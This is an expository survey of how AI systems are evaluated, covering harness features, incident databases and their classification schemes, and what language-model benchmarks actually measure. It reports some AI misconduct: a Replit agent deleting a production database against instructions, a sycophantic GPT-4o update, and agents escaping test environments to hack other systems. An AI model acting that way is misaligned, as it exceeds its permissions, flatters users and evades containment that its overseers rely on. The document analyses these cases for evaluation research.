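Many developers test a model with an evaluation harness rather than writing their own tests. A harness is a program that runs the model on a set of tasks, scores its answers and reports the results. *Towards Evaluation Engineering* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 57 of these tools.

Deterministic scoring, such as checking for an exact match with the expected answer, is available in 89.5% of them. The alternatives, including scoring by judgement and measuring efficiency, are each available in 38.6% to 59.6%. Correctness is therefore the easiest property to test when a task has a known answer.

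Only 22.8% of the harnesses can quantify the uncertainty of a score. If one loan model gets 900 of 1,000 applicants right and another gets 905, most harnesses would rank the second higher without indicating that the difference could easily be luck. Only 8.8% can alert developers when a score falls between runs, and 7.0% can test a model on samples of real user traffic.

The researchers also used a language model to classify 16,560 reports from the harnesses' users, after checking its labels against human labels. Missing features accounted for 24.3% of the reports, poor documentation for 20.3% and inadequate checks on data for 17.2%. Another 8.3% concerned calculations that ran but gave wrong results.

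This last group matters most for the eight properties, because a wrong score can hide a failure or indicate one that doesn't exist. In one harness, the same Llama model scored 0.615 or 0.070 on a set of trivia questions, depending on which software ran the model. On BBQ, a test of social bias, the harness treated certain answers as "unknown", so it misclassified more than 8,000 answers without warning when someone used it with a differently arranged dataset. A developer could have mistaken this error for a fairness failure in the model, or for evidence that the model was fair.

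Zhao and colleagues count features and user reports, so their percentages do not show how often developers test each property. For example, a harness may support efficiency measurements that hardly anyone uses.

### Comparing the three pictures

| Property | Research papers, to 2019 | Test code in 11 projects | Practitioners' 128 answers, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 38.7% | In at least 90% of projects | About 19% |
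| Model relevance | Fewer than 6 papers | Counted with fairness | Not among the top four |
| Robustness | 26.8%, with security | "Data poisoning" in at least 90% of projects | Not among the top four |
| Security | Counted with robustness | 0% to 2% of tests by area, with privacy | Not among the top four |
| Data privacy | Fewer than 6 papers | Counted with security | One answer |
| Efficiency | Fewer than 6 papers | In at least 90% of projects | About 6% for latency |
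| Fairness | 12.0% | 2% to 6% of tests by area | About 6% for bias, plus two answers on fairness |
| Interpretability | Fewer than 6 papers | Includes tests of which features matter | Not among the top four |

Correctness ranks at or near the top in all three sources, and privacy receives little attention. The percentages are not comparable across columns because they count different things. A paper may report months of work on one property, a test case may take a few minutes to write, and one practitioner can give several answers.

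The sources differ most on efficiency, which almost every project tests but few of the surveyed papers study. Developers can test a model's speed with methods they have used on ordinary software for decades, which may leave researchers little new to publish.

Researchers and developers both seem to test robustness often, but they often mean different things by it. Much of the research is about finding small input changes that cause a trained model to make wrong predictions. In the 11 projects, about a quarter of the test cases check how a program handles errors and invalid inputs, such as whether it rejects a word where it expects a number. These tests fit the IEEE definition of robustness, but a loan model could pass all of them and still change its prediction when an applicant rounds their income.

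The practitioner survey is too small to settle these differences. One of its 22 participants mentioned privacy. Even if they had been a random sample, the share of all practitioners who think of privacy could plausibly be anywhere from almost zero to about 23%. The participants also came from only three kinds of organisation, so other industries may have different priorities.

None of these studies measures how often each property fails. If the lender's developers write 150 tests for correctness and one for fairness, those counts show how they spent their time, but not whether the model wrongly refuses more women than men. A property may have few tests because it seldom fails or because nobody knows how to test it. The second reason could easily apply to security, since the practitioners rated resistance to malicious use as the hardest attribute to test.

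## Incident records of deployed systems

An incident is a publicly recorded event in which a deployed AI system caused or nearly caused harm. Test suites cover only the failures developers anticipated, but incidents are recorded because of their actual or potential harm, so they can include failures that nobody tested for. Many of these failures violate one of the eight properties, but some violate none.

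### Products that do not work

In *The Fallacy of AI Functionality*, Raji, Kumar and colleagues (2022) argue that companies, policymakers and even critics of AI tend to assume that AI products work. Auditors of hiring tools, for example, often check whether a tool selects enough people from protected groups, but rarely check whether it can identify good employees.

To challenge this assumption, Raji and colleagues used AIAAIC, a repository of incidents and controversies compiled with the help of journalism professionals. From more than 800 cases, they kept 283 from 2012 to 2021, all involving supposedly AI-based or data-driven technology whose failure had caused the reported harm. They labelled each case with the element or cause of the failure, then merged and regrouped the labels over several rounds into four classes containing ten kinds of failure. The last column of the table adds the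 closest of the eight properties, which are not part of their classification.

| Class | Kind of failure | Example | Closest property |
|---|---|---|---|
| Impossible tasks | Conceptually impossible | Inferring criminality from a face | None |
| | Practically impossible | Predicting crime from police records | None |
| Engineering failures | Design | A cheating detector that found 97% of English tests suspicious | Correctness |
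| | Implementation | A benefits formula based on corrupt records | Correctness |
| | Missing safety features | A smoke alarm that an accidental gesture could switch off | None |
| Failures after deployment | Lack of robustness | A search engine that answered a question about seizures with a list of what *not* to do | Robustness |
| | Adversarial attack | Printed masks that fool face recognition | Robustness or security |
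| | Unanticipated interaction | Police searching a face database with unsuitable photos | Robustness |
| Communication failures | Overstated capabilities | "AI" bookkeeping done mostly by human accountants | None |
| | Misrepresented capabilities | Face recognition promoted to police with unsuitable settings | None |

Five of the ten kinds have no matching property. Raji and colleagues do not report how many of the 283 cases belong to each kind, so the share of incidents with no matching property can't be calculated from their paper.

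The relevant requirement for the cheating detector was correctness, particularly a low rate of false accusations. The testing company ETS used voice recognition to look for people who had taken English exams in the UK on behalf of others. It classed 58% of 58,459 tests as invalid, and the government began cancelling visas before it had an expert opinion on the method. Experts later put the error rate between 1% and 30%. If those rates applied to the invalid results, between about 340 and 10,200 of them were wrong.

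### A task no model could do

A task is conceptually impossible if nothing plausibly connects the inputs to what the model is supposed to predict. In 2020, researchers at Harrisburg University announced a system that would predict criminality from a person's face "with no racial bias". Critics replied that the only plausible connection was bias in who gets labelled a criminal. A task is practically impossible if no one can collect the necessary data. Police records, for instance, depend on which victims report crimes and where officers patrol, so they don't show where all crimes happen.

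The correctness formula compares a model's prediction with the true label, but some tasks have no usable true label. Suppose a lender buys a model that rates applicants' honesty from photographs. Nobody can observe honesty directly, so the seller trained and tested the model on loan officers' impressions, which it matches for 900 of 1,000 applicants. The model might also give stable ratings when the photographs change slightly, answer quickly, make equally few errors for men and women, and come with faithful explanations. It could pass tests for all eight properties without measuring honesty.

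The model arguably does violate correctness, if the true label is the applicant's honesty rather than an officer's impression of it, but a tester cannot observe honesty. A correctness test can show that a task is hopeless only if the outcome is observable. For example, if the model had to predict repayment from photographs that contain no information about it, a test on past loans would show that it did no better than guessing. The test fails when somebody replaces an unobservable outcome with one that is easy to record, as happened in a milder form with the billing codes used to train the sepsis model.

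### A false claim about a product

In 2018, the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) used Amazon's face-recognition product, Rekognition, to compare members of Congress with a database of mugshots. Rekognition falsely matched 28 of them at its default setting. Amazon replied that police should require a confidence of 95% or 99%. But according to Raji and colleagues, Amazon had promoted the product with thresholds of 80% or 85% and recommended higher ones only in manuals that users did not read.

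None of the eight properties covers a company's false claims about its model, because the claims are not part of the model. Suppose a company sells two lenders the same loan model, which is right 90% of the time, but tells the second lender that the figure is 98%. The model is equally correct, robust and fair for both lenders, but the company has misled the second. A correctness test can expose the false claim, but a developer could not fix it by repairing the model. The bookkeeping company in the table had hardly any model to test.

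Calling the failure a false claim also suggests a different legal remedy. Raji and colleagues note that the US Federal Trade Commission can act against misleading product claims without proving intent to deceive, but they found no case of defective software leading to a product-liability verdict.

Their taxonomy focuses on how the product itself was connected to the failure and leaves out failures in the surrounding infrastructure or environment.

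### Failures that gave no signal

A failure can continue for a long time if the measurements people rely on still look normal. In *Evaluation Blindness*, Bajaj (2026) collected 36 incidents from verifiable public sources, such as court documents, regulatory filings and company reports. Bajaj classed 19 of them (53%) as silent, meaning that no monitoring alert went off and people discovered the problem only through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

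Air Canada's chatbot told a grieving passenger that he could apply for a reduced fare after travelling, although the airline had no such policy. Nothing in the system checked the chatbot's answers against the real policy. A tribunal held the airline liable.

| What failed | Incidents | Silent |
|---|---|---|
| Safety or legal compliance | 13 | 8 |
| Connection between the model and other software | 10 | 4 |
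| Evaluation or monitoring | 5 | 5 |
| Model behaviour, which drifted over time | 4 | 2 |
| Infrastructure | 4 | 0 |

The 53% figure is rough. Failures of evaluation or monitoring count as silent by definition, and excluding them lowers the share to 14 of 31, or 45%. Even if the 36 incidents were a random sample, the 95% interval would be about 37% to 68%. The sample is not random, because incidents that reach courts and regulators tend to be severe. It also includes the UK Post Office's Horizon accounting system, which is conventional software.

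Bajaj labelled all the incidents alone. A second engineer then labelled what had failed in 20 of them and agreed with Bajaj every time, but did not check whether the failures were silent.

Automated monitors seem to miss many failures. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. The study covered incidents in routine operation, so it probably depends less on cases serious enough to reach court.

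A failure is silent when the measurements in place do not detect it. Silent failures can violate any of the eight properties, so silence is not a ninth property. Bajaj cites an AI agent whose accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while the diversity of its outputs fell by a factor of 6.5. Similarly, if the lender monitored only crashes and response times, both could look normal while the model wrongly refused hundreds of people.

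### How incident databases classify

Incident databases differ in what they include. Sidhu and colleagues report that the AI Incident Database includes alleged harms and near misses, while the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) counts an event as an incident only if it has led to harm.

Most classification schemes sort incidents by harm or by cause. One harm-based scheme, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, separates tangible harms, such as injury, from intangible ones. Another, from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has seven domains. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), a study of 1,901 incidents, lists them as discrimination and toxicity; privacy and security; misinformation; malicious actors and misuse; human-computer interaction; socioeconomic and environmental harms; and AI system safety, failures and limitations.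 Fairness failures would mostly belong in the first domain. Correctness and robustness failures would often both fall in the last, so a developer could not tell from these labels which of the two properties a system had violated.

Outsiders seldom know why a system failed, so cause-based schemes have to work with very little information. In *A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents*, Pittaras and McGregor (2022) label each system's goal, its technology and the technical causes of its failure. When a report omits the technology or cause, experts infer it from what they know and from earlier incidents involving similar systems. This is practical, but an early mistake could influence later labels. Pittaras and McGregor assigned the first 41 incidents an average of 3.78 technical causes each and marked 51% of all labels as only "potential".

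A third approach uses several scales. *Classification Schemas for Artificial Intelligence Failures* (Scott and Yampolskiy, 2019) classifies failures by who suffered what kind of harm, whether the failure was accidental, negligent, intentional or malicious, how preventable it was, and at what stage it arose. The first stage, "concept", concerns whether building the system was a good idea at all, so an impossible task would fit there. Scott and Yampolskiy acknowledge that their labels for intent and preventability are subjective.

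The AI Incident Database hosts several classification schemes, but Sidhu and colleagues found that nobody had applied any of them to the whole collection. They see some value in the variety, since classifying harms and classifying causes serve different purposes.

Each scheme's scope strongly affects which failures it can include. In *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026), three language models sorted 6,639 incidents into 20 security categories, and the correct label for a biased hiring tool was "out of scope". Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026), in *The Agent Incident Registry*, likewise exclude conventional classifiers that decide eligibility, so the loan model could not appear in their registry, however unfair it was.

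### Do coders agree?

Few of these projects measured whether independent coders assign the same labels. The best figures come from *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a study of 1,331 incidents involving children. Two people independently coded a sample of 150. Their chance-corrected agreement was 0.73 for the category of harm and 0.67 for the way the system failed. Firm conclusions conventionally require more than 0.80, so Jiao and colleagues treat their findings about failures as provisional.

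The coders disagreed most about whether a system had broken social norms or formal rules, and about whether a user had acted improperly or maliciously. The eight properties don't include either distinction, so coders using the properties might avoid these disagreements. They would probably have others, such as whether a wrong answer on unusual data is a failure of correctness or robustness.

Kumar and colleagues had a second person review all 487 records in their registry. They rightly report no agreement figure, because the reviewer could see the existing labels.

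No published study appears to have labelled a collection of incidents with the eight properties. The nearest is *The AI Incident Database as an Educational Tool* (2023), which took 31 issues that students had found interesting and sorted them by the value at stake: 16 concerned safety, 8 fairness, 5 autonomy, 1 privacy and 1 transparency. These figures reflect the students' interests, so they don't measure how common each kind of failure is. But 21 of the 31 concerned safety or autonomy, which are not among the eight properties.

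Even a complete set of property labels would not give failure rates. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, explain that the number of recorded incidents depends on how readily people report them, how widely people use the systems and how often each use causes harm. If complaints about the loan model rise from 10 to 20 while applications rise from 10,000 to 40,000, the complaint rate halves.

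It is also unclear what counts as one incident. Mengesha and colleagues searched the AI Incident Database for conversations in which chatbots encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it. They found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025. The 2024 entries described 2 cases, but the 2025 entries represented an estimated 10,014 to 110,025 cases, because some entries summarised many conversations.

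### Four incidents from 2025 and 2026

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released a GPT-4o update that made ChatGPT excessively eager to please. OpenAI says in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company began withdrawing the update on 28 April. The Decoder (2025) reports that OpenAI had given users' immediate "thumbs up" ratings too much weight in training.

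Some of this behaviour fits the eight properties. If the model confirms a user's false belief, it violates correctness. If its answer to a factual question changes with the user's stated opinion, it violates robustness, which a tester could check by asking the same question with opposite opinions attached. But there is no true label for how warmly to praise a poem or whether to encourage someone's anger, and the flattering answers may even have been correct if judged by the thumbs-up ratings.

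The main failure was therefore that OpenAI trained the model towards a goal the company did not want. Former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler told Fortune (2025) that the behaviour contradicted OpenAI's specification, which has a section against sycophancy. The behaviour was clearly a failure because it violated a stated requirement, but none of the eight properties describes that requirement well.

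**Anthropic's infrastructure faults.** In August and early September 2025, users of Anthropic's Claude models complained that answers had become worse. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* describes three faults: some requests went to the wrong servers, some answers contained odd characters or broken code, and the system chose lower-quality responses too often. In a report quoted by Willison (2025), Anthropic said that infrastructure bugs alone were responsible and that it never reduces quality because of demand.

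This incident counts as a correctness failure because users received worse answers. It could also count as a robustness failure, since Zhang and colleagues allow the perturbation to affect the framework as well as the data. An engineer could not tell from either label that the model itself was not the cause and that retraining it would not have helped.

Briefly's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs Behind Claude Performance Issues* reports that the faults initially looked like normal variation in performance. The routing fault affected 16% of requests to one model in the worst hour. A similar fault in the loan system could easily go unnoticed. If 16% of applications went to a server on which the model was right 80% of the time instead of 90%, overall correctness would fall only to 88.4%, which is within the sampling error of a test on 1,000 applicants. None of the four infrastructure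 failures in Bajaj's small sample was silent, but the Claude case shows that such failures can be hard to notice.

In July 2025, a coding agent on the software platform Replit reportedly deleted a production database. Kumar and colleagues report that it did so during a code freeze, despite repeated instructions not to make changes.

The correctness label fits because the agent did the opposite of what it was told, but a correctness score would count the deletion as one failed task, the same as a misspelt heading. Security fits less well, since nobody attacked the system or accessed it illegally. The labels also leave out two failures of oversight: the agent was able to delete the database, and no person had to approve the deletion. Raji and colleagues would probably call these missing safety features. In the ISO/IEC quality model, they come closest to user controllability.

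Reuters reported in December 2026 that Anthropic and OpenAI had both disclosed cases in which AI agents got out of test environments and hacked other systems. This was a security failure for the owners of those systems, but the agent's own failure is harder to classify. Zhang and colleagues' definition of security concerns attacks on a system by people, whereas here the agent broke into other systems. Correctness may not fit either, because an agent could leave its environment and still complete the assigned task. The agents violated containment, the requirement that an agent act only where its developers allow it to, which is not one of the eight properties.

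| Incident | Labels that fit | What the labels leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o | Correctness and robustness, for factual questions | The wrong training goal |
| Degraded Claude answers | Correctness; arguably robustness | Nothing about the requirement, but they do not locate the fault |
| Deleted database | Correctness | Excessive permissions and no human approval |
| Agents leaving test environments | Security, for the hacked systems; perhaps none for the agent | Containment |

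### Misuse, wrong goals and poor oversight

An incident can also fit none of the labels. In 2023, students at a Spanish secondary school used a commercial app to make fake nude images of female classmates from ordinary photographs. The app may have worked as its makers intended. The students had legal access to it and did not need to manipulate it, so the incident does not meet the definition of a security failure. The app also did not leak private data, because the images were invented. Testing whether the app served its users well would have missed the harm, since the victims never used it.

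Failures caused by wrong goals can be equally hard to classify. Scott and Yampolskiy include among their examples scheduling software at Starbucks that matched staffing to each hour's business but gave employees erratic hours. The software may have solved its assigned problem correctly and quickly, in which case it violated neither correctness nor efficiency.

These failures are common in the incidents that Jiao and colleagues studied. Of the 1,331 incidents, they attributed 779 primarily to deployment, design and governance, 297 to misuse, 196 to the model's technical behaviour and 59 to privacy. The first two groups make up 81%. However, this figure comes from public reports about children, and choosing one primary cause per incident hides the others. For example, the coders attributed one incident to lack of robustness because a school's weapons detector mistook a bag of chips for a gun,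 but armed police also handcuffed the student without anyone first confirming the alarm.

A defender of the eight properties could answer that misuse, wrong goals and poor oversight are not properties of a model. The company that built the weapons detector could measure its false alarms, but could not test how every school would respond to them. If poor oversight counted against the model, the same model would pass at one school and fail at another. Keeping the categories separate also helps assign responsibility. Jiao and colleagues hold developers responsible for technical failures and platforms responsible for controlling misuse.

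But the whole system affects users, not only the model. The false alarm and the police response both harmed the student, who would have gained little from learning that only the false alarm was a property of the model. Kumar and colleagues likewise write that "agent failures are system failures", because the harm depends on an agent's tools and permissions as well as its model. *Why Does the LLM Stop Computing* (2026) examined 705 failures reported by users of open-source language models, and traced the main problems to software environments, configuration and deployment rather than flaws in the models. Vinay (2025), in *Failure Modes in LLM Systems*, lists 15 kinds of system-level failure, including incorrect use of tools and changes between versions.

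The defence is reasonable for a company that supplies only a model. It is much weaker for a company that runs the whole service, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT, or for a lender that decides how to use its model's predictions. In Idaho, officials who reviewed appeals against the state's faulty benefits formula said they had neither the authority nor the expertise to question it. A more accurate formula would have produced fewer wrong decisions, but the people affected by them would still have had no effective appeal.

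The lender can turn many of these failures into requirements for the whole system. It could require a person's approval before an agent deletes customer records, and a tester could check this by ordering a deletion and seeing whether the system stops for approval. But no requirement on the software or the staff would make photographs reveal honesty, so the lender's only remedy for the honesty model is not to use it.

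## Benchmarks of language models and agents

The formulas for the eight properties mostly assume a model that outputs a label or a numerical score. Language models write text, and agents also take actions, so testers have changed how they score models and what they require of them. Their benchmarks cover most of the eight properties and several new ones, but the benchmarks' names often don't accurately describe what they measure.

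### Scoring text and actions

If the lender uses a language model to summarise applicants' bank statements, many different summaries of one statement would be acceptable, so a tester cannot just look for an exact match with one right answer. *A Unified Evaluation Framework for Trustworthy Large Language Models* (Raza, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways to score a language model. The tester can compare its text with a reference answer, calculate which of several fixed answers it gives the highest probability, ask another model to judge the text, or run the output if it is computer code. The same model can score differently when it chooses among fixed answers than when it writes its own.

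A model that judges another model is a test oracle, and it can be wrong. In *LUDIUS* (2026), a benchmark of social behaviour in household robots, the AI judge agreed with the majority of three people on about 90% of a sample of scoring criteria, about as often as the people agreed with one another. At that rate, if a bank-statement summary had to meet five criteria and the disagreements were independent, the judge would agree with the majority on all five for about 59% of summaries.

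The same input can also produce different outputs, because language models usually generate text partly at random. *Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi et al., 2026) separates this variation from variation in the judge's scoring. On one of its ten measures of how agents work, scores differed by 0.05 on average when the same judge scored the same record again, by 0.08 when another judge scored it, and by 0.14 when the agent repeated the task. But on two of the ten measures, rescoring a record changed the score more than rerunning the agent did. Testers should therefore check whether the judge caused a difference between two runs before attributing it to the agent.

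Raza and colleagues score agents on their whole sequence of actions, which they call the trajectory, because checking only the final result can miss failures along the way. For example, an agent that updates the lender's customer records might leave every record correct but email a copy to the wrong person in the process.

### Suites arranged by property

HELM, an influential 2022 suite from Stanford University, measured language models on seven qualities instead of accuracy alone. In 2023, DecodingTrust assessed the trustworthiness of GPT models from eight perspectives. In 2024, TrustLLM set out eight dimensions of trustworthiness and tested models on six of them. The table compares all three with the framework that Raza and colleagues proposed in 2026.

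| Property | HELM | DecodingTrust | TrustLLM | Raza and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Accuracy | – | Part of truthfulness | Capability |
| Model relevance | – | – | – | – |
| Robustness | Robustness | Three kinds | Robustness | Robustness, without adversaries |
| Security | – | Within robustness | Within safety | Within safety |
| Data privacy | – | Privacy | Privacy | Within safety |
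| Efficiency | Efficiency | – | – | Efficiency |
| Fairness | Fairness; bias | Fairness; stereotypes | Fairness | Fairness |
| Interpretability | – | – | Transparency (not tested) | Transparency |
| *Additions* | Calibration; toxicity | Toxicity; machine ethics | Truthfulness; refusal of harmful requests; machine ethics | Harmful outputs and actions; human oversight; governance |

Robustness and fairness appear in all four, while model relevance appears in none. Raza and colleagues do check for contaminated benchmarks, but they treat contamination as a question of test quality. They distinguish robustness from security by whether an adversary is involved.

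Refusal of harmful requests is probably the most important addition. A model that gives a user working instructions for making a poison may be correct, fast and robust, but it may endanger people who never use the model. A refusal score has the same weakness as the robustness formula, because a model that refuses everything gets a perfect score. Researchers therefore built separate benchmarks for over-refusal, the rejection of harmless requests. Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) found in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* that models with higher refusal scores tend to do worse on over-refusal, so testers need both scores.

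Machine ethics requires a model both to recognise wrongdoing and to avoid acting wrongly itself. Testers can score recognition against people's judgements, much like correctness, but a model that scores well could still deceive a customer. Not acting wrongly has no counterpart among the eight properties.

Raza and colleagues score each dimension separately, from 0 to 4, so that a high capability score cannot hide a safety problem. An agent's safety score is 0 if at least 20% of its actions are unsafe, whatever its other safety results. This rule is sensible, but the 20% threshold looks lenient for an agent that can approve loans. They have not yet tested the framework on deployed systems.

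### Where hallucination belongs

A hallucination is a claim that a language model presents as fact although its source material or the world does not support it. TrustLLM counts hallucination as a failure of truthfulness, but it belongs under correctness in Zhang and colleagues' scheme. If a lender receives a summary of a bank statement that includes a salary payment the bank statement doesn't contain, the summary is wrong, and the bank statement is the oracle for checking it.

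One objection is that truthfulness involves more than accuracy. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) describes a distinction between truthful statements, which match the world, and honest ones, which match what the model "believes". A model might read an income correctly and still repeat the applicant's inflated figure to please them. That would be dishonest, and honesty may deserve its own category, but the figure in the summary is still wrong. A model can also hallucinate without being dishonest.

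A stronger objection is that an invented answer is worse than no answer. Suppose two models each answer 900 of 1,000 questions about bank statements correctly. On the other 100, the first model invents every answer, while the second invents 20 and abstains on 80. Both score 90% under the correctness formula, although the first invents five times as many answers. This difference is a reason to report invented answers and abstentions separately, as testers do with missed cases and false alarms, but it doesn't require a new property.

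Misplaced confidence requires a further property, calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches how often it is right. HELM already measured calibration separately from accuracy, and Ren and colleagues show why the choice of measure matters. The Brier score averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome (1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one). Suppose one model is right 90% of the time and always 90% confident, and another is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. Both are perfectly calibrated, but their Brier scores are 0.09 and 0.24 (lower is better), because the score also depends on accuracy.

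Ren and colleagues found that, across language models, accuracy had a 95.5% correlation with performance on the Brier score, but only a 20.1% correlation with performance on a measure of calibration error alone. A hallucination stated with 99% confidence can therefore violate two requirements, because the answer is wrong and the confidence is misleading.

Invented explanations are an exception because they are mainly failures of interpretability, not correctness. A false reason for refusing a loan, for example, prevents the applicant from understanding the decision.

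### Do the scores measure different things?

Benchmarks that measure the same property should rank models similarly, and their rankings should agree less with those of benchmarks that measure other properties. Social scientists call these two conditions convergent and discriminant validity. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that two mathematics benchmarks should correlate more strongly with each other than with a history quiz. If they don't, they may only be measuring general ability.

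Ren and colleagues applied this idea to safety benchmarks. They collected the scores of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, such as school mathematics and medical questions, and put every benchmark on the same scale. They used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of scores that varied most between models. This combination explained about 71% of the variation, so they used it as each model's capability score. Finally, they calculated the rank correlation between the models' capability scores and their scores on each safety benchmark, where a higher score always meant safer behaviour.

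| Benchmark | What it tests | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| BBQ, clear questions | Answering when the text settles the matter | 76.8% |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 33.2% |
| BBQ, ambiguous questions | Avoiding stereotypes when the text leaves the matter open | −37.3% |
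| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text-based games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's preferred answer | −66.8% |

The capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By that standard, TruthfulQA is hardly distinguishable from another capability test, which supports placing most hallucinations under correctness. Fairness looks more separate from capability. The negative figures reflect that more capable models were more sycophantic, so sycophancy is not independent of capability.

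Ren and colleagues worry about "safetywashing", in which a developer presents a more capable model as progress on safety. A high correlation between a safety score and capability cannot prove that the score measures only capability, because the correlation could also arise if developers gave their more capable models more safety training. The improvement can still be useful even when the correlation is high. A lender benefits from fewer invented payments whether the reduction comes from safety research or from a larger model.

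Desai and colleagues made this kind of comparison on a much larger scale, with 53 models and 56 benchmarks, 48 of which they kept for the main analysis. Benchmarks for the same safety concept, such as bias or refusal, often ranked models quite differently. But rankings from reasoning and knowledge benchmarks were about as similar across the two categories as within each one.

Benchmark results sometimes depended more on a test's format than on its subject. Among benchmarks of reasoning, comprehension and refusal, sharing a scoring format predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as testing the same concept did. Gender-bias scores also agreed better with racial-bias scores from the same benchmark than with gender-bias scores from another benchmark.

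The fairness benchmark BBQ seems to measure reasoning ability rather than bias. For example, a model might be told that Maria and John often go to the gym, then asked who is strong. The right answer is that there isn't enough information to tell. A model may answer "John" because it is biased or because it reasons badly. BBQ's accuracy score correlated more strongly with reasoning benchmarks than with other bias benchmarks, yet it is often the only bias result that companies publish with a new model.

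In DecodingTrust's fairness test, a model predicts from a personal profile whether someone earns more than $50,000, and its score gets worse the more its predictions differ between groups. A model that reflects real inequality more accurately may therefore get a worse score. This is a long-standing problem with demographic parity, which even a model with perfect predictions violates when the groups' true rates differ.

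These results show that some benchmarks have misleading names, but not that fairness and correctness are the same property. Two valid fairness tests could also disagree because they use different definitions of fairness. Desai and colleagues did not remove the effect of general ability from their comparisons, so general ability may explain part of the agreement between capability tests. They did find similar patterns in older and newer models.

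*Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) qualifies Ren and colleagues' method. It examines R-Judge, a benchmark in which a model judges whether records of agents' work are unsafe. For the same answers, the official F1 score, which combines precision and recall, had a correlation of 0.76 with a general knowledge test, while the share of harmless records correctly recognised had a correlation of only 0.16. Whether a safety benchmark counts as measuring only capability can therefore depend on which score testers calculate from the same answers.

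Another flaw of the official score, F1, is that it rewards a program for always answering "unsafe". If a share π of the records is unsafe, this program has a recall of 1 and a precision of π, so its F1 is 2π / (1 + π). With π at 52.7%, its F1 is 0.69, higher than the scores of 5 of the 21 real models.

Wang and colleagues also compared 18 models on three agent-safety benchmarks. Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, came first on AgentHarm but last at recognising harmless records on R-Judge. AgentHarm measures how much of a harmful task an agent completes, and its score does not distinguish an agent that refuses the task from one that tries and fails, so a weak model can look safe. A small sample also suggested a trade-off between the two measures, with a correlation of −0.64 across the first seven models, but the correlation across all 18 was 0.02.

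### Right once or right every time

A high average score can also hide unreliable behaviour. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 questions that most people find easy, such as how many coffee mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions were grouped into families of four closely related ones. The five best models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, and with several tries they solved every family at least once. When they had to be right across repeated tries and related questions, they averaged 85.8%, ranging from 80.5% to 92.4%.

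Visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less with visual perception than with text. Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five models had already got wrong, so the percentages do not apply to easy questions in general.

Two models with the same single-try correctness score can fail in different ways and need different repairs. Suppose each is right 97% of the time. The first has a 97% chance of being right on each try at any question, so it gets four tries in a row right on 0.97⁴, or 88.5%, of questions. The second is always right on 97 questions in 100 and always wrong on the other three, so it gets all four tries right on 97%. Taking the majority answer from three tries would raise the first model's score to 99.7% but leave the second's at 97%.

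Failing on some repeats of the same input could count as a correctness failure, since a lender that needs four right answers in a row can treat four tries as one test case. It could also count as a robustness failure. A model that fails only when its input is changed is not robust. Repetition leaves the input unchanged, but Zhang and colleagues' definition of local robustness covers it as the limiting case of zero distance, where identical inputs must get the same prediction. A deterministic model always meets this condition, but a language model may not. Raza and colleagues also include consistency under repetition in their robustness dimension.

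*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) makes consistency a separate dimension of reliability, alongside robustness, predictability and safety, based on how engineers treat reliability in safety-critical fields. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) keeps these four and adds recoverability and governability for agents that act on the outside world or retain memory. The first paper describes its dimensions as independent of raw capability. Consistency is independent of capability by definition, because a model that always gives the same wrong answer is consistent. The score in Humanity's First Exam, however, depends on capability, because the share of questions a model gets right every time cannot exceed its average accuracy.

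The exam's result therefore combines a strict form of correctness with robustness to rewording. Consistency itself makes more sense as a ninth property because, as with backward compatibility, users can reasonably require it and testers can measure it. A lender's model that samples its words at random might give different decisions to two applicants with identical finances without any change in its average correctness. Dwork and colleagues' definition of individual fairness would also allow this if both applicants had the same chance of approval, but the refused applicant would still have good reason to complain.

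### Grouping an agent's failures by their remedy

Developers who test an agent can fix the failures they find, but they also need to know how many kinds remain undiscovered. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) presents a method for deciding when to stop testing. The method requires a rule for grouping failures into kinds. In the main experiment, two failures counted as the same kind if one concrete mitigation, more specific than "be more careful", would detect or prevent both. An AI judge applied this rule, with instructions to name the actual defect instead of a missing check wherever possible, because otherwise almost every failure could have been grouped under "insufficient testing".

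The method was tested on 5,001 real sessions with coding agents. Forty failed sessions were set aside to develop the prompts, and a concrete failure was found in 738 of the remaining 4,961. Grouping the judge's descriptions by similarity produced 538 kinds of failure, or about 1.4 failures per kind. An AI model that sorted the descriptions directly by the mitigation rule produced 451, so the count depends on who or what applies the rule.

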